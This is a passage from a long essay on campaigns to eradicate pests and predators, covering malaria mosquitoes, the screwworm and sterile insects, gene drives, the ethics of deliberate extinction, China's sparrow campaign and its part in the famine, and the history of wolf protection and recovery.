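Eradicating the mosquito also meant killing its larvae, which live in water. Sardinia had more than a million pools, marshes and other bodies of water, many of them in mountains that jeeps could not reach, so donkeys and mules carried the equipment. In the summer of 1948 some 30,000 men cut back vegetation, drained 100,000 acres of swamp and spread insecticide, with help from aircraft. At its peak, the campaign used more than three tonnes of pure DDT a week.

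John Austin Kerr, the campaign's first director, soon decided that eradication was impossible. He asked for at least a year of ecological field studies. Fred Soper, an epidemiologist at the foundation who strongly favoured eradicating mosquitoes, replied in a letter to Strode that it was a pity anyone had ever invented the word "ecology". Other officials feared that giving up would waste other people's money and give Italy's Communists a propaganda victory. The foundation replaced Kerr and continued the campaign.

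| Year | Malaria cases in Sardinia |
|---|---|
| 1946 | 74,641 |
| 1947 | 39,303 |
| 1948 | 15,121 |
| 1949 | 1,314 |
| 1950 | No new cases, 44 relapses |
| 1951 | 9, with 8 relapses |
| 1952 | 0 |

At the end of 1948 the campaign's managers announced that they had eliminated 99.93% of the mosquito's breeding places. *Anopheles labranchiae* still survived, so Kerr was right. If a hundred thousand sites had held larvae at the start, 70 would have remained, mostly in isolated country, and mosquitoes from any of them could have repopulated the valley below. The species' survival made no difference to malaria, because there were far too few mosquitoes to keep R above 1.

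The attack on the larvae was probably unnecessary. Tognotti concludes that indoor spraying would have been enough, as it had been on the Italian mainland. Cases fell by nearly half in 1947, before the largest operation against the larvae, which fits her view. *Short History of Malaria and Its Eradication in Italy* calls the project a failure that polluted the island and cost much more than the work elsewhere in Italy. The project did fail as the experiment Strode had wanted, but it was a great, if overpriced, success for Sardinians, who had lived with malaria since antiquity.

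People eradicated the malaria parasite from Sardinia but settled for keeping the mosquitoes that carried it scarce, and the regional government went on controlling them for decades. Finding the last mosquitoes was hardly worth the effort because people already had nearly everything they wanted, unlike the American sheep owners who never got rid of coyotes.

### Two mosquitoes in the Americas

Soper had some reason for his confidence, because he had already removed a malaria mosquito from Brazil. *Tackling the unfolding Anopheles stephensi crisis in Africa* reports that the African mosquito *Anopheles gambiae* reached the port of Natal in about 1930, probably on a French ship from Senegal. Genetic tests on museum specimens have since shown that it was a close relative, *Anopheles arabiensis*. The entomologist Raymond Shannon found larvae within three weeks and raised the alarm, but officials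 were busy with yellow fever. By the time a major epidemic broke out in 1938, the mosquito had spread over 54,000 square kilometres. Few people in the region had any immunity, and 13% of those who fell ill died, according to *Malaria in Brazil*.

Soper took charge in 1939. His service eventually had about 4,000 guards, according to *A historical perspective on malaria control in Brazil*. They mapped the infested region, ran fumigation posts on the roads leading out of it, and tried to keep a ten-mile-wide belt around it free of the mosquito. Inside the belt they treated water with Paris Green, an arsenic-based poison, and in some places they also sprayed houses. The work started at the beginning of the rainy season and went badly at first, and the service had to treat 114,000 people for malaria. But the next dry season helped, and by 1942 the mosquito had disappeared from the north-east.

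Eradication was easier in Brazil than in Sardinia because the African mosquito lived close to villages, where inspectors could find its larvae, while the Sardinian one also bred in remote marshes and mountain streams. The African mosquito also occupied a single, fairly dry region that guards could surround. This fits Bomford and O'Brien's observation that eradication works best soon after a species arrives, though Soper's job would have been much smaller if officials had listened to Shannon in 1930.

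The Sardinian campaign eliminated malaria but not the mosquito that carried it. The Brazilian campaign eliminated the African mosquito from Brazil, which ended a severe malaria epidemic, but native mosquitoes also carried the disease, and about six million Brazilians a year were still catching it in the early 1940s.

Soper also campaigned against *Aedes aegypti*, the mosquito that spreads yellow fever in cities. *The importance of vector control* describes how health officers in Havana, Rio de Janeiro and other cities had brought it under control early in the century and then lost interest. In 1928 yellow fever broke out again in Rio, where the mosquito had become abundant. From 1930 Soper's inspectors went from house to house, searching for adults and larvae and oiling the water in containers. He wanted to eradicate the mosquito so that a later generation could not undo the work by neglecting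 it.

In 1947 the governments of the Americas agreed to eradicate *Aedes aegypti* from the whole hemisphere. By the early 1960s, 18 countries had done so, including Brazil. But the United States did not begin a serious national effort until 1964 and abandoned it five years later, and Venezuela and several Caribbean islands never got rid of the mosquito either. Its eggs can survive for months without water, so they can spread in old tyres and other cargo. The mosquito reinvaded one country after another, and by the end of the century it was back in nearly all of them and spreading dengue.

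A project like this fails if any one country fails. If 20 countries each have a 95% chance of removing the mosquito, the chance that they all succeed is about 36%. The United States also had little to gain by finishing. It had not had a yellow fever epidemic since 1905, and a good vaccine had been available since the 1930s, so most of the benefit of eradication there would have gone to its neighbours.

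### Knipling's sterile males

House-to-house searches work for an insect that lives in people's water jars, but the New World screwworm, a fly, can live almost anywhere. Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, was working on it in the 1930s. The female lays her eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals, and the maggots eat living flesh. An untreated animal may die. Ranchers had to inspect all their livestock at least twice a week, which was impractical on a large ranch, and they could do nothing about infested deer.

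Knipling noticed in 1937 that male screwworms mate repeatedly, while females usually mate only once. If a female's only mate were sterile, none of her eggs would hatch. People could therefore suppress the species by breeding huge numbers of flies, sterilizing them and releasing them so that the males would mate with wild females.

Knipling (1955), in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication*, set out the principle. Suppose an area has 1 million wild females and 1 million wild males, and that the population would otherwise stay the same size. Each generation, people release 2 million sterile males, which compete equally for mates. The number of wild females in the next generation is then

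wild × wild ÷ (wild + sterile)

In the first generation, one male in three is fertile, so a third of the females reproduce and the next generation has 333,333 females. There are still 2 million sterile males, so they now outnumber the wild males by six to one.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males for each wild male | Females with a fertile mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 33% |
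| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 14% |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,807 | 0.06% |
| 5 | Fewer than 1 | – | – |

An insecticide that killed two-thirds of the insects in every generation would do equally well at first, but it would leave more than 12,000 females after four rounds and take 13 to get below one. Sterile males, unlike bounty hunters, become more effective as their targets become scarce, because they search for the females themselves and there are more of them for each female.

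The example assumes that the insects only just replace themselves. If they would multiply by L in each generation, the formula gains a factor of L, and the population shrinks only when

sterile > (L − 1) × wild

When L is 5, people need more than four sterile males for each wild one to shrink the wild population. If they released 2 million against 1 million, the wild population would grow to about 1.7 million. A table in *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* gives an example whose figures imply fivefold growth. With 9 million sterile males released each generation, the wild population falls from 1 million to 500,000, then to 131,580, about 9,500, 50 and zero.

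This creates a tipping point. If L is 5 and 2 million sterile males are released, a wild population of 600,000 of each sex grows, but one of 400,000 collapses. A release too small to work in summer can therefore work in winter, after cold has killed most of the flies. Knipling had noticed that screwworms were sparse in winter. USDA ARS's *The Life and Vision of Edward F. Knipling*, a memoir by his child, puts the density at perhaps 25 to 50 flies per square mile.

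Knipling had no way to sterilize the flies until 1950, when his colleague Arthur Lindquist read an article by the geneticist Hermann Muller about radiation damage. Raymond Bushland, who had learned to rear screwworms on ground meat, found with a colleague that X-rays could sterilize males without stopping them from mating. The radiation breaks chromosomes in the sperm, so the embryo dies soon after fertilization. In cages with nine sterile males to each fertile one, only 10% of the females produced fertile eggs, as the model predicted. Van der Vloedt and Klassen describe these experiments and the later field trials in *The development and application of the sterile insect technique*.

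Bushland's team first tried releasing sterile screwworm flies on Sanibel Island, five kilometres off Florida. About 80% of the egg masses there were sterile, but the screwworm survived, probably because females that had already mated kept arriving from the mainland. The team then tried Curaçao, 64 kilometres from Venezuela. Releasing 78 sterile flies per square kilometre each week had little effect, but when they roughly doubled the number, the screwworm was gone within seven weeks.

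### The screwworm's removal and return

Florida's ranchers heard about Curaçao and persuaded politicians to pay for a campaign, which began in 1957. Baumhover recalls in *A Personal Account of Screwworm Eradication* that a severe winter helped by killing the flies across northern Florida, and that the programme cleared the whole Southeast in less than a year instead of the expected two. The United States declared the screwworm eradicated in 1966.

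Flies could still cross from Mexico, and American cases jumped from 473 in 1971 to about 95,000 in 1972. Lasting control required pushing the fly further away, so the United States and its partners cleared Mexico by about 1990 and then moved south through Central America to Panama. The land is narrower there, so a barrier of sterile flies needed far fewer insects than one along the Mexican border. The method also worked in Libya, where screwworms had arrived in 1988 and infested 20,000 square kilometres. Planes brought in tens of millions of sterile flies a week from Mexico, and the outbreak ended in 1991.

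Eradicating the screwworm from the United States required permanent spending at the edge of the cleared area, like Alberta's rat inspections. The spending was small compared with the losses it prevented, but it was easy to cut. The programme once released 500 million sterile flies a week, and the plants that produced them later closed. David Taylor, an entomologist who worked on the programme for many years, blamed "somewhat overconfidence with the success of the program" in an interview quoted in KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*.

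In 2023 the screwworm broke through the barrier. It spread through every country in Central America and reached Mexico in late 2024. By October 2026 those countries had reported more than 209,400 infested animals and 2,850 infested people (Gibbs, 2026, *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*). In June 2026 US officials confirmed a case in a three-week-old calf at La Pryor, Texas, about 50 miles from the border (Hanna and Bynum, 2026, *What to know about the New World screwworm fly*).

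The American outbreak looked minor at first, with 30 cases in June, 14 in July and four in August. Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, cited the low numbers as a success. The government reopened an Arizona port to Mexican cattle, and Texas lifted restrictions on some infested zones in September, as USDA APHIS's *Current Status of New World Screwworm* records.

Then the weather became more favourable to the fly. *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* (Charles, 2026) reported more than 100 cases in November. *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (Texas Business Brief, 2026) put the total at 218 infested animals by 4 December. Texas had 163 of them, and its count of 37 in the latest week was a record. *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026) reported that no person had been infected inside the United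 States by mid-November, but that restrictions on moving livestock and pets covered all or part of 31 Texas counties.

Two hundred cases is far fewer than the 95,000 of 1972, but that outbreak also followed a quiet year. The main obstacle is a shortage of sterile flies, which Davies (2026), in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*, reported was hampering the response. Rollins said in June that beating the outbreak would take 400 to 500 million flies a week, when the only plant, in Panama, was producing 100 million. A second plant opened in southern Mexico that month. A larger one in Texas, due to open in April 2027, will be able to release 300 million a week, which would bring the supply to about the level Rollins wanted.

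The delay matters because, under Knipling's formula, the ratio of sterile to wild flies falls as the wild population grows if the supply of sterile flies is fixed. Van der Vloedt and Klassen recommend at least ten sterile flies for each wild one. A supply that could have stopped the flies in Panama may be much too small for an infested area that reaches Texas. Winter should help by reducing the number of wild flies, and the programme's best chance may come when the new plant opens, if their numbers have not recovered by then.

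### How a gene drive would work

Sterile insects leave no descendants, so people have to keep releasing them. A gene drive would let the insects themselves spread a harmful genetic change from one generation to the next.

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half of its offspring. A gene drive raises that share with a molecular tool, usually CRISPR, that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When a mosquito inherits the drive from one parent, the tool cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap. Nearly all of the mosquito's sperm or eggs then carry the drive, so nearly all of its offspring inherit it.

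Suppose the copying always works, the drive does no harm, and it starts in 1% of the relevant chromosomes. Its share nearly doubles in each of the first few generations, from 1% to 2%, 4% and 8%. It passes 70% in the seventh generation and 99% in the ninth. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at about 1%.

A gene drive can also spread while doing harm, if the harm comes late. Researchers can insert it into a gene that females need to reproduce, choosing one for which a single working copy is enough. While the drive is rare, almost every mosquito that inherits it gets it from only one parent and can still reproduce. Once it is common, many females inherit it from both parents and are sterile. Males continue to spread it, and the population crashes.

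Andrea Crisanti's group at Imperial College London tested this in *Anopheles gambiae* and published the results in 2018. They put the drive into a gene called *doublesex*, which controls whether a mosquito develops as a male or a female. Females with two copies of the drive developed some male features and could neither bite nor lay eggs. The researchers started two caged populations with the drive in an eighth of the gene copies, and both died out within 7 to 11 generations. In a later trial, in larger cages with conditions closer to the wild, the mosquitoes died out within a year.

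The choice of gene mattered because earlier drives had failed in cages when mutations arose that kept the drive from cutting the gene. A mosquito with such a mutation is immune to the drive, and if its gene still works, its descendants take over. The target in *doublesex* hardly varies among *Anopheles* mosquitoes, apparently because almost any change there stops the gene from working, so a mutation that blocks the drive usually doesn't help the mosquito.

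Cage experiments are still a poor guide to how a gene drive would spread across a continent. Caged mosquitoes mix freely and cannot leave, while wild ones live in scattered populations that shrink in the dry season. A drive might wipe out the mosquitoes in one valley before any of them carried it to the next, and mosquitoes without the drive could then move back in. Billions of wild mosquitoes also have far more chances than a few hundred caged ones to produce a resistant mutation that works.

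Field tests have moved slowly. Target Malaria, a research consortium that includes the Imperial group, planned to begin in Burkina Faso with modified mosquitoes that had no drive. It released sterile males in 2019 and a second strain in August 2025, and the government ordered it to stop later that month. By the end of 2025 nobody had released a gene-drive mosquito in the wild. Some researchers are working on a different kind of drive that would leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to carry the parasite, which would reduce c in the formula for R instead of the number of mosquitoes.

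### Whether to make a species extinct

Better methods raise the question of whether people should eradicate such species everywhere. Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) considered this question for screwworms, malaria mosquitoes and rodents in *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, published in *Science*. The group included ethicists, conservation biologists and geneticists. They concluded that deliberately making a species extinct could be acceptable, but only extremely rarely.

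Most of them thought the screwworm qualified. It still lives across most of South America, where releasing ordinary sterile flies would probably cost too much, but researchers have engineered a cheaper strain whose female larvae die unless they get the antibiotic tetracycline. A factory can therefore rear females for breeding and then produce only males for release. Males also take less radiation to sterilize than females, which leaves them fitter. If people released these males without sterilizing them, their daughters would die and their sons would pass the trait on for a few generations. Adding a gene drive would keep the trait spreading for much longer.

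Kaebnick and colleagues give several reasons to go ahead:

- Screwworms cause great suffering in wild and domestic animals, and people who die of an infestation die slowly and painfully.
- They kill livestock and so threaten food supplies.
- The resurgence in Central America suggests that local eradication may never be permanent.
- North and Central America have gone without the fly for years with no known serious ecological damage.

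However, the screwworm may limit deer numbers and provide food for predators, although some research suggests that it is not ecologically vital. It may also have intrinsic value, meaning value apart from anything it does for others. Philosophers disagree about whether a species has such value merely because it is a species. People who believe that every species has it have a serious reason to object to eradication, and evidence that screwworms kill cattle doesn't address that objection.

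The argument from the resurgence is weaker than it looks, because the barrier in Panama failed after governments had let most of their capacity to produce sterile flies disappear. They may need to maintain a better barrier, which would be cheaper than a campaign across South America and would not end a species. But South Americans would still have the screwworm, and governments seem bad at paying for protection against a danger that nobody has seen for decades.

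Kaebnick and colleagues see no need to make the malaria mosquito extinct, although the case for doing so would seem stronger, since malaria kills more than half a million people a year. They argue that people can eliminate *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes malaria, and leave the mosquito, as happened in Sardinia. Together, bed nets, vaccines, better health care and perhaps gene drives could eliminate the parasite. Kaebnick and colleagues accept that suppressing mosquitoes locally may be necessary in Africa. They also point out that eliminating *Plasmodium* would be a deliberate extinction, though one much easier to justify.

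Opponents have concentrated on the technology, although if it is wrong to make the screwworm extinct, it is wrong whether the method is a gene drive or the release of sterile males. In October 2025 the members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a proposed moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wildlife. Supporters of a moratorium argue that nobody understands the risks well enough, and that people cannot recall a modified organism once it has spread. This is a good objection to a powerful gene drive, which could cross a border without the neighbouring country's consent, but a much weaker one to sterile males, which disappear soon after the releases stop and have aroused hardly any public opposition in the Americas.

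Another worry is that accepting one extinction will make others easier to accept. The Hastings Center, the bioethics institute where Kaebnick works, published a follow-up essay denying that his group's argument gives much support to "an aggressive God Squad", the nickname of a US government committee that can exempt projects from the Endangered Species Act. The argument applies only when a species causes terrible harm, eradicating it poses little ecological risk and there is no adequate alternative. A dam or an oil field that threatens a rare fish would not meet the first condition, because the fish is not harming anyone.

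Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that a dislike of parasites, or a belief that some species rank below others, may influence people's willingness to eradicate the screwworm. They point out that many conservationists hold that every species has equal intrinsic value, yet readily remove parasites such as the condor louse from the endangered animals they are trying to save. If they are right, the harms they list don't fully explain the group's own judgement about the screwworm.

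Kaebnick and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about rats and mice. Gene drives could remove these animals from islands more humanely than poison does, but an animal carrying one might escape and spread it worldwide. Kaebnick and colleagues would not accept any real risk of that, and they know of no commentator who would, although rats threaten many other species with extinction and people have fought them for centuries. Researchers are trying to design drives that would die out after a while or affect only the rats on one island. Premise 1 of the pest analogy, that humans remove animals that threaten their interests, leaves out this kind of restraint, since even people who want every rat on an island dead may want rats to exist elsewhere.

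## Campaigns that backfired, and why people stopped

Kaebnick and colleagues wanted to rule out gene drives for rats before anyone could release one. China's leaders stopped killing sparrows only after insects had spread through the crops and the country was already starving. American sheep owners never suffered comparable harm from killing predators, and most of the pressure to stop came from people who didn't own sheep.

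### The sparrow campaign and China's famine

Between 16.5 and 45 million people starved to death in China from 1959 to 1961. Historians have long suspected that the campaign against sparrows contributed. Although sparrows eat mostly grain in winter, insects such as locusts and planthoppers can make up 70 to 80% of a fledgling's diet in spring and summer. But the government was also forcing farmers into communes, pushing steel production and taking too much grain from the countryside, so the famine alone is not evidence that killing sparrows contributed to the deaths.

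Frank and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the sparrows from other factors. Nobody had counted China's sparrows before the campaign, so they estimated where the birds had lived. They used a standard ecological model and modern sightings from eBird, a database of birdwatchers' records, to work out which soils, elevations, temperatures and rainfall suit sparrows. They scored each county on how well it matched those conditions. Provinces with higher scores had also reported killing more sparrows per square kilometre, though the relationship was loose.

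Harvest figures were also unreliable, because officials in the late 1950s inflated them to meet their targets. So the researchers used county gazetteers, histories that local committees compiled mostly in the 1990s, when they had little political reason to exaggerate. For 1954 to 1965, the sample covers 610 rural counties, of which 421 grew rice and 495 grew wheat.

The comparison rests on a simple equation:

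harvest = county's usual level + national change that year + b × sparrow score + unexplained remainder

The researchers estimated b separately for each year, relative to 1957. The county's usual level accounts for lasting differences such as soil, and the national change accounts for anything that affected all counties equally. Suppose two counties each harvest 60,000 tonnes of rice before the campaign, when one has few sparrows and the other has many. Afterwards the harvest falls to 53,000 tonnes in the first county and 50,000 in the second. In the equation, the 7,000-tonne drop common to both counties is the national change, and the second county's additional 3,000-tonne drop is the effect of losing more sparrows.

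Before 1958, harvests in counties with high and low sparrow scores moved roughly in parallel. They then diverged, and returned to their earlier relationship in about 1965. The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the sparrow score, the typical distance of a county from the average.

| Outcome | Difference per county | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
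| Rice, 1958–1961 | 3,129 tonnes less a year | −5.3% |
| Wheat, 1958–1961 | 1,145 tonnes less a year | −8.7% |
| Sweet potatoes, 1958–1961 | 1,263 tonnes more a year | +7.4% |
| Deaths in 1960 | 3.3 more per 1,000 people | +9.6% |

Sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts do less damage, so farmers plagued by insects had a reason to switch to them. This result is weaker than the others because only 206 counties had data, and the increase for 1958 to 1961 disappears when the researchers allow for differences in population.

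### Why the lost grain killed so many

The state bought grain from each county under a quota and redistributed it. Suppose a county harvests 100 tonnes and delivers 22, leaving 78 for its own people. If the harvest falls to 85 tonnes and the quota rises to 25, only 60 are left. The county then has 23% less food, although its harvest fell by only 15%.

Similarly, the counties that had lost the most sparrows harvested less while the government demanded more from them, probably because officials expected land without sparrows to yield more. In 1960 Tan Zhenlin, a vice premier, declared that "sparrows have mostly been eradicated, crop yield has been growing steadily". The government did not adjust the quotas until 1961. The extra deaths were concentrated in 1960, although the wheat losses were largest in 1961. Frank and colleagues conclude that killing sparrows would probably not have caused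 all these deaths without the procurement rules.

They estimate that the campaign reduced China's rice and wheat output by about 27 million tonnes, nearly 20% of the output lost during the famine, and caused nearly two million deaths, about 6.5% of the famine's total.

The crop losses are the more convincing result. Other policies of the Great Leap Forward could have produced the same pattern if officials had enforced them more harshly in places that suited sparrows. The effect on harvests remained when the researchers accounted for communal dining, political purges, cattle slaughter and steel production. But they had these measures only for whole provinces, so they could have missed harsher enforcement in particular counties. They also had no insect counts, so the claim that killing sparrows led to more crop-eating insects rests on contemporary reports and the biology of the birds.

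The campaign's other targets are less of a worry. Rats, flies and mosquitoes thrive in many of the same places as sparrows, so the score partly reflects them too, but killing them should have raised harvests by saving grain from rats and protecting farmers from diseases spread by flies and mosquitoes.

Estimating the death toll requires further assumptions. Over 1958 to 1961 as a whole, the effect of the sparrow score on deaths is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A simpler comparison of the higher-scoring half of counties with the other half gives about five extra deaths per 1,000 people a year. The national total also depends on assuming that counties with a score of zero lost nobody to the campaign, and that what happened in one county did not affect others. Grain taken from hard-hit counties may have kept people alive elsewhere. Part of the gap in death rates would then be lives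 saved in those other counties, and the total would be too high. Locusts flying into counties that had never had many sparrows would make it too low. Two million is a reasonable central guess, but the true number could be well above or below it.

### How the damage reached Mao

Before China's campaign to kill sparrows began, the biologist Zhu Xi warned Mao that Frederick the Great of Prussia had tried to get rid of sparrows in 1744, suffered an outbreak of insects and had to import sparrows from abroad. Zhu also described cities in America and Australia that had imported sparrows to eat pests, and he asked for more research. Mao could have tried the campaign in one province and waited for a harvest, which would have delayed the national campaign by a year.

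Reports from local officials were unreliable during the campaign. They claimed both many dead sparrows and large harvests because their superiors wanted both, so the figures seemed to show that the campaign was working. The damage was harder to hide in 1959, when insects stripped the leaves from trees in many large cities. That November, the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a report on the harms and benefits of sparrows, with detailed data on what they ate. Mao dropped the birds from the list of pests four months later. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union to replace those killed, though Frank and colleagues had trouble confirming this.

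People who exterminate an animal for their own benefit may stop when they find that doing so harms them, but they can do great damage first. The sparrows recovered partly by luck, because the species survived in neighbouring countries and breeds quickly. If the campaign had destroyed the last population of a useful insect-eater, Mao's change of mind would have come too late to save it.

### Limits on predator killing in the United States

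American biologists also had an example of predator killing that backfired. In 1906 the federal government made the Kaibab Plateau in Arizona a game preserve, where it banned deer hunting and employed men to kill mountain lions, wolves and coyotes. The deer multiplied, ate most of what they could reach, and starved in large numbers in the mid-1920s. Aldo Leopold, a forester who had shot wolves in the Southwest as a young man, came to believe that killing predators produced such herds. The Kaibab became a textbook case, although the ecologist Graeme Caughley showed in 1970 that estimates of the peak herd ranged from 30,000 to 100,000. He also pointed out that ranchers had removed many of their sheep and cattle, which left more food for the deer.

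The federal poisoning programme grew despite decades of criticism from biologists. In 1964 a committee led by Leopold's son Starker reported that the government was killing far more animals than the damage justified. A second committee, led by the ecologist Stanley Cain, went further and recommended that the government stop poisoning predators. Its report came soon after the public learned that poisoned carcasses meant for coyotes in Wyoming had killed eagles, which were more widely admired.

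In February 1972, President Nixon issued an executive order banning the use of poison to kill predatory mammals and birds on federal land, and barring federal agents from using it elsewhere, except in emergencies. He said the notion that "the only good predator is a dead one" was no longer acceptable. The Environmental Protection Agency then cancelled approval for strychnine, cyanide and Compound 1080 as predator poisons, extending the restriction to private ranches.

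These limits applied to only one method, and federal agents kept killing coyotes with traps and guns, sometimes shooting from aircraft. The limits were also partly reversed when the agency approved a spring-loaded cyanide device for coyotes in 1975 and President Reagan revoked Nixon's order in 1982. But bait stations never again covered half of the West.

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 made it illegal to kill, harm or harass animals on the endangered list, and it required federal agencies to make sure that their projects did not threaten a listed species' survival. The House of Representatives passed the final version by 355 votes to 4. The Congressional Western Caucus notes in *H.R. 845 The Pet and Livestock Protection Act* that the government listed the gray wolf in 1974, and argues that the species has since recovered.

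By then the lower 48 states probably had fewer than a thousand wolves, nearly all of them in northern Minnesota. Ranchers in Wyoming could support or ignore the Act in 1973 without expecting to lose calves to wolves. Minnesota's farmers did have wolves nearby. In 1978 the government moved the state's wolves to the less protected "threatened" category, and federal trappers could then kill those that attacked livestock.

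### Returning wolves to Yellowstone

In 1995 and 1996 federal biologists released 31 Canadian wolves in Yellowstone and 35 in central Idaho. Ranchers fought the plan. In response, the government classed the wolves as an "experimental" population, which allowed ranchers to shoot a wolf they caught attacking livestock on private land. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, paid for animals that wolves killed. By 2020 roughly 6,000 wolves lived in the northern states where the species had recovered, according to a press release carried by Common Dreams (2020).

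Many people supported the wolves' return because they expected it to restore the park's ecosystem. After rangers killed the last packs, elk ate young willows and aspens along the streams, and rangers spent decades shooting elk to keep their numbers down. Beavers need willows for food and dams, so they mostly disappeared from the area. Supporters argued that wolves would eat elk, and the willows and beavers would then come back. Ecologists call a chain of effects like this a trophic cascade.

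Elk did decline, from about 19,000 in the northern herd in the early 1990s to about 4,000 in 2013. Wolves were one cause, but bears and mountain lions were also increasing, and people were shooting elk that left the park. William Ripple, Robert Beschta and colleagues at Oregon State University argue that the effect on plants was very large, and reported in 2025 that the volume of willow crowns along streams had grown by about 1,500% in two decades. Daniel MacNulty of Utah State University and others objected that Ripple's group had calculated volume from the plants' height and had compared different plots in different years.

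An experiment by Thompson Hobbs and colleagues at Colorado State University points to a smaller effect. Starting in 2001, they fenced elk out of some streamside plots, built small dams in others to imitate beavers, and did both in a third group. After twenty years, willows had grown best in the third group. Willows in ordinary plots had recovered much less, even though there were far fewer elk by then. Hobbs attributes this to streams cutting deeper into the ground after the beavers left, which put the water out of reach of the willows' roots. Without beaver dams the willows grow poorly, and they stay too short for beavers to return.

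The experiment seems the better evidence, because the researchers changed one thing at a time and compared the results. But it covers only a few small streams, and willows and aspens have clearly grown taller in some parts of the park. Seventy years without wolves probably did damage that bringing them back has only partly undone.

### Stakes, knowledge and concern

People may have stopped killing predators because they had less to lose, because they learned more ecology, or because they came to care about the animals. All of these changed at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each mattered.

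People came to have less to lose from predators. The United States had about 56 million sheep in 1942 and fewer than 20 million by the early 1970s, when only about one American in twenty lived on a farm. Europe changed in a similar way. *Long-term dynamics and distribution of large carnivores in Poland* describes how Poland and other countries treated wolves as a major threat after the Second World War, and attributes the recovery since the 1970s to legal protection, changes in land use and the movement of rural people to cities. In Italy, people abandoned many mountain farms, which left fewer flocks for wolves to attack and more forest for them to live in. Wolves would therefore have partly recovered even if nobody's opinion of them had changed.

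Ecological knowledge did much less on its own. Zhu Xi was right about the sparrows, but Mao ignored him. American biologists criticized predator poisoning for decades while the number of bait stations rose, and their reports mattered in 1972 because many voters were by then willing to listen. The Yellowstone dispute is further evidence, because there is little sign that support for wolves weakens when researchers find that the willows have hardly benefited. Support would be expected to weaken if people wanted wolves mainly for the sake of the willows.

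Concern for animals is harder to measure, and some of what looks like concern is interest in their value to people. Congress justified the Endangered Species Act by the "esthetic, ecological, educational, historical, recreational, and scientific value" of species to the nation and its people. It did not mention the animals' suffering or any right to live. Concern is also selective. The public objected to the poisoning of eagles but still lets exterminators use poisons that take days to kill rats.

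However, lower stakes can explain only why people stopped killing wolves, not why they paid to truck wolves in from Canada. Someone with nothing to fear from wolves and no interest in them would leave them alone. To bring wolves back, people had to want them to exist, and surveys suggest that more people did over time. Kelly George and colleagues repeated a 1978 survey in 2014 and found that the share of Americans with a positive attitude to wolves had grown by 42%.

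In 2020, Colorado voters decided, by about 51% to 49%, to bring wolves back. Denver and other cities supplied most of the majority, while most of the rural western counties, where the wolves would live, voted against. People in Denver may sincerely care about wolves, but wolves put them at almost no risk. The western counties' votes are a fair indication of how much people with calves to lose share that concern.

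Governments can reduce that conflict by sharing the cost. *Use of European Funds and Ex Post Evaluation of Prevention Measures*, a study of wolf damage in northern Italy, puts compensation for all large carnivores in Europe at about €28.5 million a year, or roughly six cents per EU resident. Sweden pays Sámi reindeer herders according to how many predators live or breed in their area, regardless of their losses. Herders therefore earn more when there are more predators, the reverse of a bounty. Nineteenth-century governments probably didn't consider such schemes, and few could have afforded them.

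### Recovery and looser protection

Europe had at least 21,500 wolves by 2022, about 58% more than a decade earlier, according to *Physiological Responses and Safety Evaluation of Combined Fremont™ Snare and Medetomidine–Ketamine–Acepromazine Immobilization*, a study of captured Italian wolves. Italy had about 100 wolves left in the 1970s, after a long effort to remove them because they threatened livestock and occasionally people.

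As wolves returned, farmers asked for permission to kill them, and governments have begun to give it. In 2025 the European Parliament voted 371 to 162 to approve the Commission's proposal to lower the wolf's protection status, according to its press release *Wolves*. *Directive (EU) 2025/1237* (2025) gives member states until 15 January 2027 to change their laws, but also lets them keep strict protection. A country that allows hunting must still keep its wolf population viable over the long term.

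Germany's Bundestag made the wolf a huntable species in 2026, with a season from July to October. According to the broadcaster DW, the government argued that wolves had killed or injured 4,300 farm animals in 2024 and that protecting herds had cost €23.4 million. That is about 28 cents per German, though the burden may be heavier for shepherds, who have to put up the fences.

Under the new law, regular hunting has to wait until the states have drawn up management plans, according to *Frage-Antwort-Papier Wolf im Jagdrecht* (2026), a guide from the German hunters' association (Deutscher Jagdverband). Bavaria had prepared its own rules, including the option of a statewide quota. The federal law blocked them when it took effect on 2 April, to the regret of Bavaria's hunting minister, according to the Bavarian government's *Bundesjagdgesetz bestimmt aktuell über Wolf* (2026).

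The European public doesn't quite agree with either side. *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth* reports a survey of 10,807 people, carried out before the change in EU law. Respondents were glad that wolves, bears and lynx had recovered, but opposed further growth and hunting. It would be hard to stop the growth without hunting. The 58% rise in wolf numbers over ten years is about 4.7% a year. Under the formula for the killing threshold, people would have to kill roughly another 4.5% of wolves each year to stop that growth, or about 900 a year in the EU, unless the wolves run out of suitable places to live first.

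Legal protection for wolves in the United States has changed repeatedly. The first Trump administration removed the gray wolf from the endangered list in 2020, and a federal court reversed this in 2022, according to RFD-TV's *House Advances Bill to Remove Gray Wolves from Endangered Species Act*. The ruling did not affect Idaho, Montana and Wyoming, where wolves had already lost federal protection and hunters kill them every year. Safari Club International, a hunting group, notes in *SCI Applauds Executive Order Directing Review of Gray and Mexican Wolf ESA* (2026) that administrations of both parties have tried to reduce the wolf's protection since 2003.

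In December 2025 the House voted 211 to 204 to remove gray wolves from the endangered species list and bar courts from reviewing the decision, according to Cowboy State Daily's *House Passes Bill To Delist Wolves Co-Sponsored By Hageman* (2025). Supporters tried to pass the Senate version by unanimous consent in August 2026, but Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey objected. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming congresswoman who co-sponsored the House bill, published an account titled *Hageman Says Wolf Delisting Bill Stalled By 'Elitist East Coast Politicians'* (2026). Her complaint is partisan, but the division it describes is real, since New Jersey has no wild wolves.

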